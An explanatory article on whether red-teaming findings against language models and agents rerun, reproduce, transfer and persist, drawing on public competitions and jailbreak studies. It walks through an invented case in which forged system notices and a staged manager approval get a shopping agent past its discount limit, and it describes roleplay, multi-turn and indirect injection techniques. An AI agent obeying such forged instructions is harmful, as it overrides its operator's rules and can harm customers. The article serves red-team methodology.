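# How well manual red-teaming findings reproduce and generalise across AI models and over time

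## What a red-team finding is and what it may be taken to show

Red teaming an AI system means deliberately trying to make it misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. The systems tested are mostly large language models, which produce text in reply to text, and agents, which are language models that can use tools to do things like search a database, send an email or place an order. In manual red teaming, people write the attacks and adapt them as they go. In automated red teaming, software or another model generates, varies and runs them. A finding is a recorded case in which an attack made a system misbehave. Developers cite findings as evidence that they looked hard for problems, and critics cite them as evidence that a system is unsafe. Both may be overstating what findings show, since a single recorded failure establishes little by itself.

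The term "red teaming" was used in cybersecurity, for staged break-ins to computer networks, before it was applied to language models. Language-model researchers began asking crowdworkers to goad chatbots into offensive replies, at first in a few thousand conversations. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, did this on a much larger scale at the AI company Anthropic. In open-ended conversations, 324 crowdworkers in the United States tried to make an AI assistant say something harmful, producing 38,961 attacks, which the company released for others to study. The practice reached a wider public in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The organisers' press release, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, counts 2,244 people testing models from eight companies. Mislove (2023), in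 *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, written for the White House science office that had helped to design the event, describes it as the first public event of its kind. CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported from the following year's conference that "AI red-teaming" had become shorthand for attacking a model by writing prompts, as opposed to breaking into the software around it, and this narrower sense has remained in use.

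### An invented case, and the terms for it

Suppose an online shop runs a shopping agent. The agent's standing instructions (its system prompt) forbid discounts above 20 percent, but its ordering tool accepts any price the agent enters. A tester posing as a customer asks for 60 percent off, and the agent refuses. She then sends a message formatted like a notice from the shop's own system, saying that the limit does not apply in this session. The agent places the order at 60 percent off, and she saves the transcript. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar real attack, in which a fake policy notice planted in a product review misleads a shopping assistant.

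The tester's message is a prompt injection, meaning instructions that make an agent act against its rules or its user. Strictly speaking, it is not a jailbreak, which is an input from the user that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to build a weapon. The shop told the shopping agent to refuse large discounts, but nobody trained the model inside it to do so. The injection is direct because the tester typed it into the chat. If she had put the same notice in a product review for the agent to read while helping another customer, it would have been an indirect prompt injection, and the victim might have been that customer instead of the shop.

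She attacked a target system, which is the model together with its system prompt, settings, tools and filters, as tested. If the shop adds a filter that screens incoming messages for forged notices, the target system changes even though the model doesn't, and her transcript is evidence about the old system.

A judge, which may be a person, a rule or a model, also has to decide whether the attack succeeded. For the shopping agent, the judge can be a rule that checks whether the order tool received a price below 80 percent of the list price. It is harder to judge what a model says. Ganguli and colleagues had each crowdworker rate their own success from 0 to 4. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found many kinds of judge: lists of refusal phrases, trained classifiers, language models with grading instructions, and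 human annotators. These judges can disagree about the same response.

Researchers usually summarise many judgements with an attack success rate (ASR), and 66 of the 76 papers report one. Wan and colleagues define it as the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. Some researchers also compute it over goals. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports both the share of user sessions that ended in a violation and the share of target behaviours that attackers brought about. The two rates can differ widely. If the tester sends 200 messages in pursuit of ten different forbidden sales, and six messages succeed but achieve only three of the ten sales, her ASR is 3 percent by attempts and 30 percent by goals.

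### Four levels at which to state the finding

The tester can report her finding in at least four ways. She can report the prompt, which is the exact text that produced a forbidden sale when she sent it to this agent. She can report a template, which is the text with a slot for the request, and claim that other forbidden sales will go through when she puts them in the slot. She can report the technique, which is the idea behind the text, here imitating a message from an authority that the agent obeys. Or she can report the weakness in the model that the technique exploits, which is presumably a failure to tell the shop's instructions apart from words a customer typed.

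All of these levels appear in practice. Some of the crowdworkers whom Ganguli and colleagues paid by the task found a template that asked for an insulting term for some group, beginning with some letter. By changing the group and the letter, a worker could produce any number of attacks with little thought. The same researchers describe a technique, the roleplay attack, in which the attacker asks the model, in any wording, to speak as a malevolent character. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks in their data once by strategy and once by similarity of wording, because two attacks that share a strategy may look nothing alike. The 2024 DEF CON challenge was aimed at weaknesses. Its organisers, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, wanted major flaws in a model and were no longer interested in one-off jailbreaks.

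It is useful to keep the levels apart because a finding can fail at one and hold at another. Suppose the shop hears about the tester's message and blocks that exact text. The prompt no longer works, but the template does, because she can change the product and a few words and still get her discount. The shop then blocks everything with the layout of the forged notice. The template now fails, but the technique of imitating authority still works if she sends a message that poses as a reply from the warehouse database. Next, the model's developer trains it to distrust any claim of authority in a customer's message. This stops the technique, but the weakness may remain, because the agent still cannot tell who wrote what, and the tester can forge earlier conversation in which it appears to have already agreed to the discount.

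At each of these stages, the shop and the tester can both be right when the shop says it has fixed the problem and the tester says the attack still works, because they are talking about different levels.

The narrow statement can also be true while the broad one is false. The prompt might succeed every time while the template built from it fails. For example, the tester may have happened to ask for a discontinued lamp, for which a steep discount looked plausible, and the same notice might fail with a new television. She may also have misread the weakness. Perhaps the agent gives in to anyone who asks twice, and the notice had no effect. She could check this by asking twice without the notice in a number of fresh sessions and comparing the results. Without such a control, her transcript supports only a statement about a prompt, and her claims about techniques and weaknesses are conjectures,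 though quite possibly good ones.

The higher levels are also harder to test. Anyone who has the prompt can send it again, but testing a technique requires writing a new message that uses it. If that message fails, the cause may be the technique or the way the message was written.

### The existence proof and five further claims

On its own, the transcript is an existence proof. It shows that this target system broke its policy on at least one input, which refutes the claim that the agent never sells below the ceiling. Language models ordinarily choose their words partly at random, so the same message may not produce the same reply. Let *p* be the probability that the agent makes the forbidden sale when it receives the tester's message. The transcript shows that *p* is greater than zero, but *p* could be 1 or one in fifty.

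A red-team finding is an existence proof only if the record is accurate and the judge is right that a breach occurred. Zou and colleagues describe a participant who got a pharmacy agent to charge ten times the legal price for insulin by persuading it that the insulin was ten times as concentrated. The scenario required the agent to break the rule knowingly, which it did not do, but the automated judge still counted the attack as a success. If both conditions hold, nothing that happens later can undo the proof.

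People who cite a finding usually want more from it. Their further claims come to five:

1. The attack works again. Sent to the same target system a second time, it succeeds a second time. The share of once-successful attacks that do so is the rerun rate.
2. Others can reproduce it. Another team, working from the report, its code or its data, obtains the reported result.
3. It works on other models. The transfer rate is the share of attacks successful on one model that also succeed, unchanged, on another.
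4. It will work next year. This is persistence: the attack still succeeds on later versions of the model, or on its successors.
5. The testing that found it was thorough. Here the issue is coverage, meaning how much of a stated space of behaviours, techniques and settings the test examined.

An existence proof needs none of these, because the shop's agent still fell for the notice once, even if it never does again.

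Any of the five can hold while another fails. The tester's message might succeed nine times in ten, yet nobody outside the shop could reproduce the result because her report leaves out the system prompt. The message might usually fail on the shop's agent but usually succeed on a competitor's. It might work on every shopping agent this month and on none after the next round of updates. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) lists this first among the method's limits, because red teaming captures risks at a specific moment. A prompt can also stop working while its technique remains effective, so anyone reporting that an attack "still works" needs to specify whether they mean the prompt or the technique.

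Thoroughness, unlike the rest, is a property of the search rather than the attack. A reader cannot tell from the transcript whether the tester tried three messages or thirty thousand. More findings do not necessarily indicate a more thorough search, because they may all come from the same small part of the space of possible harms. Ganguli and colleagues describe their own dataset of 38,961 attacks as incomplete because that space is "unknown and unbounded".

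Testers have begun to ask for more than proof that a model can fail. CSET reports that participants at the 2024 DEF CON event had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs, rather than just submit a bad output. This standard bears on whether an attack works again. *To Err is AI* (2024), a case study of the event, connects it with how security researchers report software vulnerabilities, where a report must be useful to the people who fix the fault.

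Whether an existence proof is enough depends on what is at stake and who is asking. An unauthorised discount costs the shop some money, but a single leaked medical file is already the harm that the rule was meant to prevent. Zou and colleagues note more generally that one successful exploit can compromise an entire system. If a buyer is choosing between two agents and testers can produce an existence proof against both, the proofs don't help her choose, and she needs to know how often attacks succeed against each.

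### Two public competitions

Much of the evidence about reruns, transfer and coverage comes from two competitions on the Gray Swan Arena, a website where the security company Gray Swan AI pays people for breaking AI systems. Zou and colleagues report on the Agent Red Teaming challenge, and a March 2026 paper by Dziemian and colleagues reports on the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena.

| | Agent Red Teaming challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
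|---|---|---|
| Length | 8 March to 6 April 2025 | three weeks |
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41, including 4 from a pilot round |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 60,000 | 8,648 |
| Attacks kept for reruns | 4,700 | 2,679 |

In the Agent Red Teaming challenge, each scenario consisted of an agent with simulated tools, a system prompt containing its rules, and a behaviour for the participant to bring about. For example, a participant might try to get an agent acting as a medical clerk to reveal another patient's records, or a calendar assistant to delete a year of appointments. The behaviours fell into four groups: leaks of confidential information, pursuit of goals that conflict with the agent's guidelines, forbidden content and forbidden actions. New behaviours appeared each week. Some scenarios called for direct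 attacks through the chat and others for indirect prompt injection. The UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and several AI companies sponsored the event, which offered $171,800 in prizes for the number of successes, speed, and being first to break a model. Rewarding the number of successes gave participants a reason to reuse attacks that had worked, so the total may overstate how many different attacks they found.

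The Arena set a narrower and harder task, in which all attacks were indirect. The participant controlled one passage in something the agent would read, such as an email, a comment in a code file or a panel on a web page. That passage had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and reply to the user without any sign that something was wrong. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents with tools for shopping, healthcare, finance and the like, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through its screen. Attackers saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew the exact action they had to trigger, which would seldom be true in practice, but the agent had only one turn in which to go wrong. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often such attacks happen.

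The target systems were also more stripped down than commercial products. The Arena's organisers asked vendors to switch off the filters that some place around their models, and ran most models without the step-by-step reasoning that many can do before answering. A successful attack in the Arena is therefore a finding about models in that configuration.

Both competitions concealed which model was which. In the Arena, every participant saw a different random set of names in alphabetical order, so the model selected by default was effectively random. This was meant to keep people from converging on a model they had heard was easy. Ganguli and colleagues had gone further and assigned crowdworkers to models at random, without telling them which they had. Anonymity removes reputation as a source of bias but does not equalise effort, because participants in the Arena could switch between models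 as they pleased.

In the Arena, an attempt is one interaction in which the participant tries an attack and sees what the agent does, without a verdict from a judge. A submission is an attack that the participant chose to send for judging. The 271,588 attempts led to 67,634 submissions, and the organisers removed exact duplicates against the same model and scenario before counting. The organisers divide successes by attempts, which gives a success rate of 3.2 percent over the whole competition; dividing by submissions would give 12.8 percent. An attack that worked but that nobody sent for judging therefore counts as a failure.

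Judging in the Agent Red Teaming challenge began with a program that checked for the forbidden tool call or content, a majority vote of three language models, or both. Participants could appeal a rejection to a stronger model and then to a human at the UK AI Security Institute. The Arena also used programs to check the agent's actions. A language model scored the agent's visible reply from 0 to 10 for concealment and sometimes other criteria, with a pass mark of 7. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 required a pass from both the program and the language model.

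The organisers of each competition kept a smaller set of the successful attacks to rerun on the original models and on others. Zou and colleagues first applied a stricter judge, then took up to five attacks for each pairing of a behaviour with a model. With 44 behaviours and 22 models, they could have kept at most 4,840 attacks. They kept 4,700, so the models have nearly equal shares. Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine per pairing, but many pairings had fewer than nine successes and some had none, so the models that were easiest to break supplied most of their 2,679 attacks.

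Rerunning an attack also works differently in the two challenges. An Arena attack is a single passage, which the organisers can insert unchanged into the same prepared conversation for any model. Attacks from the earlier challenge may run over several turns. Zou and colleagues replay such a conversation up to the agent's last stretch of replies and let the model under test continue from there. The tested model therefore starts with the first model's earlier replies, including any concessions, presented as its own.

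## Whether the same attack works again on the same system

Suppose the shop's tester sends the shopping agent the same forged notice the next morning, and this time the agent refuses. She may suspect that the shop fixed the fault overnight, and the shop may suspect that her first result was a fluke. One success followed by one failure supports neither conclusion. An attack with a 50 percent success rate produces that sequence in 25 percent of cases, and one with a 90 percent success rate produces it in 9 percent of cases.

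### Why an identical message can get a different reply

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and the software that runs the model turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. Raising a setting called the temperature makes less likely tokens come up more often, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the token with the top score. One early draw can settle the outcome, because the shopping agent will probably refuse if its reply begins with "Sorry" and place the order if it begins with "Certainly".

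Testers can make the draw repeatable by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, or remove it by setting the temperature to 0. Neither guarantees the same reply twice, because the arithmetic itself can vary, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed has no effect on this variation. Computers round off after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), traces the problem to how servers process many users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects the order of the additions, and it depends on how busy the server is, which the tester can't see or control.

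The difference is usually too small to matter. However, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how it can swap the top two tokens when their scores are nearly equal. From that token on, the two replies may have little in common. According to *The Unseen Variable*, a summary of the Thinking Machines work, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 on a large open model gave 80 different texts. With software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) offers a similar option for people who run models on their own machines. Someone testing a commercial model over the internet generally has to accept whatever software the vendor runs.

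The number of distinct texts overstates the problem for a red-teamer, because two replies can differ in wording and still both be refusals. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) instead counted changes in the model's decision. The experiment put 876 plainly harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to four open models of modest size, at four temperatures with five seeds each. A language model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 percent of the requests received more than one label over the 20 runs. Even at temperature 0, where the five runs ought to match, 5 to 12 percent did. Some of these changes came from inconsistent labelling, which alone accounted for at least 9 of the 81 requests that changed label on one model at temperature 0. Labels were least stable where the rules are vague. They changed far more often for requests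 for copyrighted text than for any other kind, and hardly ever for the few requests about self-harm.

Agents add another source of randomness, because their next action depends on what their tools return. In some of the Arena's scenarios, a language model generated the tool results during the run, so an agent facing the same injection again might have read a different search result or error message before acting.

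All of this can happen while the target system stays the same. But the shop may also have reworded the system prompt, given the agent a new tool or put a filter in front of it, or the vendor may have updated the model without announcing it. In any of these cases, the tester sent the second message to a different system.

### Working with a success probability

If the target system does stay the same, each try succeeds with the same probability *p* and fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, *K* of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

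1 − (1 − p)^K.

If an attack succeeds on 5 percent of attempts (p = 0.05), the probability that ten reruns all fail is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. A tester is therefore more likely than not to see ten refusals in a row, even if the attack's success rate has not changed since she found it.

She can use the same formula to work out which values of p ten refusals rule out. An attack with p = 0.26 would fail ten times in a row only about 5 percent of the time, so by the usual 95 percent standard she can rule out values above roughly 26 percent but no lower ones. The table gives the limits for other numbers of reruns, calculated in the same way.

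| Reruns | If all fail, *p* is at most | If all succeed, *p* is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 3 | 63% | 37% |
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 30 | 10% | 90% |
| 59 | 5% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 99% |

The formula assumes independent tries, and it is easy to run tries that aren't independent. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports this mistake in a study of best-of-N attacks, in which the attacker makes many tries and keeps the first success. In one arm, the researchers had sent the same text 100 times to a model at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. The tries differed only through accidental variation from batching, so they amounted to far fewer than 100 independent tries. The researchers raised the temperature to 1.0 and ran everything again. They recommend checking for this problem by dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of tries. In the rerun, this ratio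 was between 0.97 and 1.

Judging errors also build up over repeated tries. If a judge mistakes 1 percent of refusals for successes, there is a 63 percent chance that it will credit an attack that never works with at least one success over 100 tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated harmful requests 100 times each, without any jailbreak, and one of its judges only checked for stock phrases of refusal. Every request got at least one reply without those phrases, so the reported success rate was 100 percent. A reply can lack those phrases and still be gibberish or useless to anyone planning harm. The study does find that repetition exposes unsafe behaviour that a single try misses, but how much depends heavily on the judge.

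### Why successes shrink on a rerun

A red team that reruns its successful attacks should expect many of them to fail, even if the system hasn't changed. Suppose a team tries 1,000 prompts once each, and 900 of them have a 1 percent chance of succeeding on each try while the other 100 have a 50 percent chance. About 9 of the weak prompts and 50 of the strong ones will succeed, for a total of 59 findings. When the team reruns those, it should expect about 25 successes, almost all from the strong prompts, so only about 43 percent of the findings will succeed again.

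The cause is selection. The team kept the prompts that succeeded, and success on one try comes partly from a high *p* and partly from luck. Only the high *p* carries over to the next try. A developer who had shipped a worthless patch between the two rounds would see more than half of the attacks stop working and could easily conclude that the patch had worked.

Rerunning the failed prompts as well would reveal the mistake. The 941 prompts that failed the first time include about 50 strong ones, and about 34 of the 941 would succeed in a second round. With the 25 repeat successes, the total would again be 59. More than half of the successful prompts would be different from those in the first round, but the overall attack success rate would still be 5.9 percent, whereas a real fix would have lowered it.

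The 5.9 percent average also can't be used as *p* in the formula for *K* tries, because the prompts differ in strength. With *p* = 0.059, about 46 percent of prompts should succeed at least once in ten tries. The true figure is about 19 percent, because nearly all the strong prompts succeed within ten tries and most of the weak ones don't.

### What reruns have found

The Arena provides rerun rates for current commercial agents. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their saved attacks on the models the attacks had originally broken, at least 50 percent succeeded again on the Claude and GPT models. The researchers describe this as similar to the rate for several models that were much easier to break, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nova 1 Premier and Qwen3 VL.

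All of these attacks had passed the judges once, and a large share did not pass a second time. Even so, they succeeded far more often on the rerun than the overall success rate would predict. Only 0.5 percent of all attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. If every attempt had had that same chance, a rerun of the 44 attacks saved from that model would most likely have produced no successes, whereas a rate of 50 percent means 22. Most of the successes against the model therefore cannot be explained by luck at a uniformly low chance. Nearly everything people tried against it had almost no chance of working, and a few attacks worked about half the time. Attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 17 times as often, at 8.5 percent, yet the successful ones were about equally repeatable, so a low attack success rate does not indicate that the successful attacks are unreliable.

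The rates are rough estimates. Each attack was rerun only once per model, which Dziemian and colleagues call potentially unreliable, and with 44 attacks, a measured rate of 50 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 35 to 65 percent. A failed rerun also does not necessarily mean that the agent resisted, because in most scenarios an agent that did the damage and then mentioned it would count as a failed attack.

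Rerunning each attack once gives an average over many attacks but shows little about any one of them. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) collected ten replies to every prompt to get a steadier measure for its work on transfer between models. It combined 33 jailbreak methods with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, and ran them on 20 open models at a temperature of 0.6. A language model scored each reply from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful to the attacker). For most prompts, all ten replies got the same score. But for nearly one in five, the replies included both a 0 and a 1, and for about a quarter, the best and worst scores differed by at least 0.75.

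Prompts that always fail have no gap, so the share of unstable prompts must be larger among those that ever work. But a prompt can produce both total success and total failure without having an even chance of working. If every reply is one or the other, an attack that works 10 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of showing both within ten replies. Angell and colleagues therefore keep two numbers for each prompt. They call the average of the ten scores the jailbreak's strength and the best of the ten its success. An attack that works 5 percent of the time has a strength of only about 0.05, but it has a 40 percent chance of getting the top mark for success.

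### When only the system prompt changes

Developers often rewrite a system prompt for reasons unrelated to security, such as making an agent sound friendlier. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how such changes can affect jailbreaks. They used three published automated methods to build jailbreaks for 50 harmful requests against seven open models in their default configuration. They then sent the same jailbreaks, unaltered, to the same models under five other system prompts. Each prompt described a personality (open, conscientious, extraverted, agreeable or neurotic), and none was designed to affect safety. The temperature was 0 throughout, and a jailbreak counted as successful only if GPT-4 rated the reply 10 out of 10.

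With one of the methods, 2 percent of the attacks succeeded on Llama-2-7B in its default configuration, and 58 percent succeeded when the system prompt described a conscientious person. With a different method on Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell from 54 percent to 2 percent when the system prompt described an agreeable person. The personalities weren't enough to make the models comply, since the bare requests failed every time under every system prompt. None of the personalities was dangerous in general, either. The conscientious prompt, for example, made no difference to Llama-2-7B when the attacks came from another method. Park and colleagues also tried 15 everyday role prompts that users had shared online. The attacks that had succeeded 2 percent of the time on Llama-2-7B succeeded 10 percent of the time when the model was playing an executive assistant, and 86 percent when it was playing a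 creative writing coach.

Some of the study's evidence is weaker than this. Park and colleagues stress that in 18 of 21 pairings of a model with an attack method, at least one personality gave a higher success rate than the default. But with five personalities to choose from, chance alone would produce that result in about 17 pairings, ignoring ties. Many of the differences amount to one or two requests out of 50. On two other sets of requests, scored by a cruder judge, the attacks on Llama-2-7B failed every time, whatever the system prompt. The models are also small, and several are years old. Still, chance cannot explain the size of the largest swings, and the jump on Llama-2-7B recurred when the researchers repeated the test with 520 requests, with the success rate rising from 1.5 to 54 percent.

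Temperature also affected the success rate. The attacks that succeeded 2 percent of the time on Llama-2-7B in its default configuration succeeded 20 percent of the time at temperature 1. A tester who reruns an attack at temperature 0 to get consistent results may therefore be measuring behaviour that customers never encounter.

So an attack on the shop's agent can stop working after a harmless edit to the agent's instructions and start working again after the next edit. If the tester's report leaves out the system prompt and the temperature, nobody can tell whether a later test repeats the original one or tests a different setup.

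### How many reruns are enough

The number of reruns needed depends on the claim. To say that an attack works more often than not, the tester needs five successes in five reruns, which put *p* at 55 percent or more. Ten out of ten is a sensible minimum for calling an attack reliable, since it puts *p* at 74 percent or more. Claiming 90 percent or more takes about thirty successes without a failure. The original success doesn't count, because the tester chose the message for having succeeded. If some reruns fail, she should report the count instead of a verdict, because seven successes out of ten, for example, are compatible with a *p* of anything from about 35 to 93 percent.

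Larsen recommends fewer samples: one at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when the samples come from a mixture of temperatures. These numbers are meant to find the label that a model's replies to a request get most often, so a request that the model refuses 17 times and answers 3 times is labelled as refused. That may be good enough for a benchmark average, but it leaves out the three answers a red-teamer is looking for.

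Showing that a fix has worked can take far more reruns than showing that an attack works. If the attack used to succeed half the time, five failures in a row are good evidence that something has changed, but if it used to succeed one time in twenty, the same level of evidence takes 59 failures in a row.

An unreliable attack can still be serious when failed tries have no consequences for the attacker. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one good answer and can ask as often as the service allows. If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance of getting one is about 60 percent after 90 tries and 98 percent after 400. With an indirect injection, the attacker can plant the text once, and every agent that reads it is another try. If ten thousand shopping agents read a product review containing an injection that works on one in a hundred, about a hundred customers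 are affected. Dziemian and colleagues argue that low success rates in general can be serious, because agents may process thousands of outside inputs a day.

Repeated tries help an attacker less when failures have consequences. If a shop blocks an account after two suspicious messages, an attacker whose messages each have a 1 percent chance of working has about a 2 percent chance per account, and has to keep opening new ones. The average over many replies is then a better guide to the danger than the attacker's best result, which is the better guide when failures have no consequences.

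## Whether other people can reproduce a technique from its report

Suppose the shop's tester sends her report to the company that built the model behind the shopping agent, and an engineer there wants to check it. He can rerun her test by copying the forged notice from the report and sending it to the same agent, which takes no skill. Or he can rebuild the technique by writing and testing his own message, working only from her description that the agent obeys messages imitating the shop's own system. A rerun can confirm only her claim about one prompt, so if she claims that imitating authority works on this agent, he has to rebuild the technique to check that.

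If his message fails, the cause may be neither the technique nor his wording, but something that her report left out.

### What a report of a hand-crafted attack leaves out

Manual attacks work partly because of skill that the tester may be unable to put into words. For example, she senses that a refusal is weak and presses on, or drops an argument that is making the agent more likely to refuse. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) cites a collection of 537 human-written jailbreak conversations as evidence that skilled people exploit the flow of a conversation in ways that single-message automated attacks don't. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that a few skilled participants had an outsized influence on the Arena results. One person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group of near-identical texts they saved, and together those attacks worked in 21 scenarios.

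Reports also tend to leave out failures. Participants in the Arena made about 31 attempts per success, and about 200 per success against Claude Opus 4.5. Suppose the shop's tester wrote 40 different notices before one worked, and she reports only that one, as an example of imitating authority. Her report is accurate, but an engineer of equal skill who writes a single notice has about a 1 in 40 chance of success, and will probably conclude that the technique doesn't work. If she had mentioned the 39 failures, he would have known to write more than one.

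### Why replaying a conversation can fail

Many manual attacks run over several messages, each responding to the agent's last reply. Suppose the tester first asks the shopping agent whether the shop ever makes exceptions to its discount limit. The agent replies that a manager can approve a larger discount on damaged goods. The tester says that her lamp arrived scratched and asks what a manager's approval looks like, and the agent describes a short note with a reference number. She sends a note like that, and the agent places the order at 60 percent off.

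The engineer now sends the same three messages in a new session. This time the agent replies to the first that there are no exceptions. In the second, the engineer asks about a manager's approval that the agent has never mentioned, so the agent offers a refund for the scratched lamp instead. The third contains a note in a format that nobody has described, so it looks like an obvious forgery and the agent refuses. The replay diverged from the original at the first reply, so the later messages no longer tested what they had tested before.

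A fixed script becomes less likely to reproduce an attack with each point at which the agent must reply roughly as it did before. If an attack has four such points and the agent replies that way 70 percent of the time at each, the script succeeds 0.7^4 = 24 percent of the time. A live tester who can rephrase once after a wrong reply, with the same chance on the second try, gets past each point 91 percent of the time and completes the attack 69 percent of the time. The script therefore misses most of the successes that a live tester would have against the same agent.

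The engineer could instead paste in the original replies and rerun only the last step, much as Zou and colleagues did with attacks from the Agent Red Teaming challenge. This keeps the conversation coherent, but it only tests whether the agent gives in after it has made certain concessions. It doesn't measure how often anyone can get the agent to make them.

Sending only the last message of a multi-turn attack is no substitute for sending the whole conversation. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examined Crescendo, a method that starts with innocuous requests and escalates gradually. The researchers gave a Llama model the same final reply with varying amounts of the preceding conversation. The more of the conversation the model received, the less its internal activity marked the reply as harmful. *Automating Deception* (2025) likewise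 found that attacks on GPT models succeeded more often, on average, with the conversation history than without it.

Direct evidence on replaying recorded human attacks is scarce. The nearest comes from *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025), which compared fixed multi-turn test cases with methods that choose their messages by interacting with the model. On one task, the fixed cases had a success rate close to zero on Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 models within a year of their release, while the interactive methods did well but needed many more queries. However, the fixed cases may have failed partly because the models had improved, and not only because the scripts couldn't adapt.

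### Rebuilding published attacks with Jailbreak Foundry

The largest measurement of how well techniques can be rebuilt comes from *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which uses three AI agents to turn papers describing attacks into working programs. A planner reads the paper, its appendices and any official code, then writes a specification with the exact prompts, settings and order of steps. A coder writes the program from the specification and tests that it runs. An auditor then compares the program with the specification line by line and sends it back until nothing is missing or different, or until a fixed number of rounds has passed. The process takes 28 minutes per attack on average.

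Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 attacks, 22 of them with official code and 8 from their papers alone. For each attack, they picked one result from its paper, usually on a GPT model, and matched the harmful requests, the target model, the attack's settings and, where feasible, the judge. On average, the rebuilt attacks' success rates were 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones.

That average makes the rebuilds look more accurate than they were, because overshoots cancel shortfalls. Individual gaps ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it, and their average size, ignoring direction, was 5.7 points. An overshoot is also a failure to reproduce. The rebuilt attack that came out 20 points too high did so partly because it had a better retry procedure, which makes it a somewhat different attack.

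Attacks seem to reproduce better when their code is available. The 22 attacks with official code came out 2.0 percentage points above their published success rates on average, and the 8 without it came out 4.5 points below. The two groups contain different attacks, so Fang and colleagues also rebuilt five of the 22 from the paper alone. Those five had an average success rate of 66.5 percent without the code and 86.3 percent with it, compared with 77.0 percent in the original papers. Most of the difference came from complicated attacks. GTA, a multi-turn method, gained 48.6 points from the code, whereas EquaCode, which is close to a fixed template, gained 5.3. The average gain of 20 points probably overstates the usual benefit, because the researchers chose some of the five for exceeding their published rates by the most when rebuilt with code.

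When a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short, a separate coding agent looked for the discrepancy and patched the program. This cut the mean shortfall from 16.2 to 7.6 points on the six attacks with the largest gaps, five of which improved. The agent did not adjust attacks that overshot, so the procedure raises the overall average by about two points.

Fang and colleagues attribute most of the shortfalls to small implementation details that papers leave implicit, such as how the prompt is laid out, when the program retries and what reply format it requires. They conclude that paper descriptions aren't inherently inadequate. The refinement results are weak support for this, since four of the six attacks had official code. The sixth attack, which didn't improve, already matched the original's logic, and the researchers suspect that message formatting and limits on reply length explain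 its shortfall. The reproduction of another attack, TrojFill, scored 15 out of 16 in a manual check of its code against the original, but it succeeded 87.5 percent of the time, compared with the 97 percent reported in the paper. Randomness between runs may account for part of such gaps, and for three attacks a language model replaced the original human judges.

When the researchers used a different model as the planner, which reads the paper, GTA's success rate dropped from 100 to 46 percent. Changing the coder instead left it at 98 percent. These are single runs, but they suggest that misreading a paper can hurt a reproduction more than weak programming does.

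These are mostly published, scripted methods, in which a program follows written steps to produce the attack, so the results are only indirect evidence about manual findings. A red-teamer's improvised conversation has no official code and often no written procedure. If GTA loses half its success rate when someone rebuilds it from a research paper, a technique known only from a paragraph and a transcript could plausibly lose more, but Jailbreak Foundry did not measure that.

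### The comparison with software security

Security researchers have long published proofs of concept, which demonstrate that a software flaw is real. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, tested how well other people can use them. Ten participants, all with more than three years' experience in security, worked in two groups that each tried to reproduce the same 150 vulnerabilities. Using only the published reports, they reproduced 42. They then drew on their own expertise, other reports of the same flaw and language models, and reproduced 76 more. They could not reproduce the other 32. For 22 of these, they couldn't set up the necessary software, often because it was proprietary or the vulnerable version was no longer available. Eight reports lacked essential information, and two failures remained unexplained.

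The form of the report made a large difference. Participants never managed to reproduce 4 of the 83 vulnerabilities that are triggered by running supplied code, compared with 28 of the 67 that are triggered by hand, by following steps or entering a given input. Dang and colleagues suggest that people who write reports with manual instructions skip details because they assume the reader already knows the system. Manual red-team findings resemble these reports.

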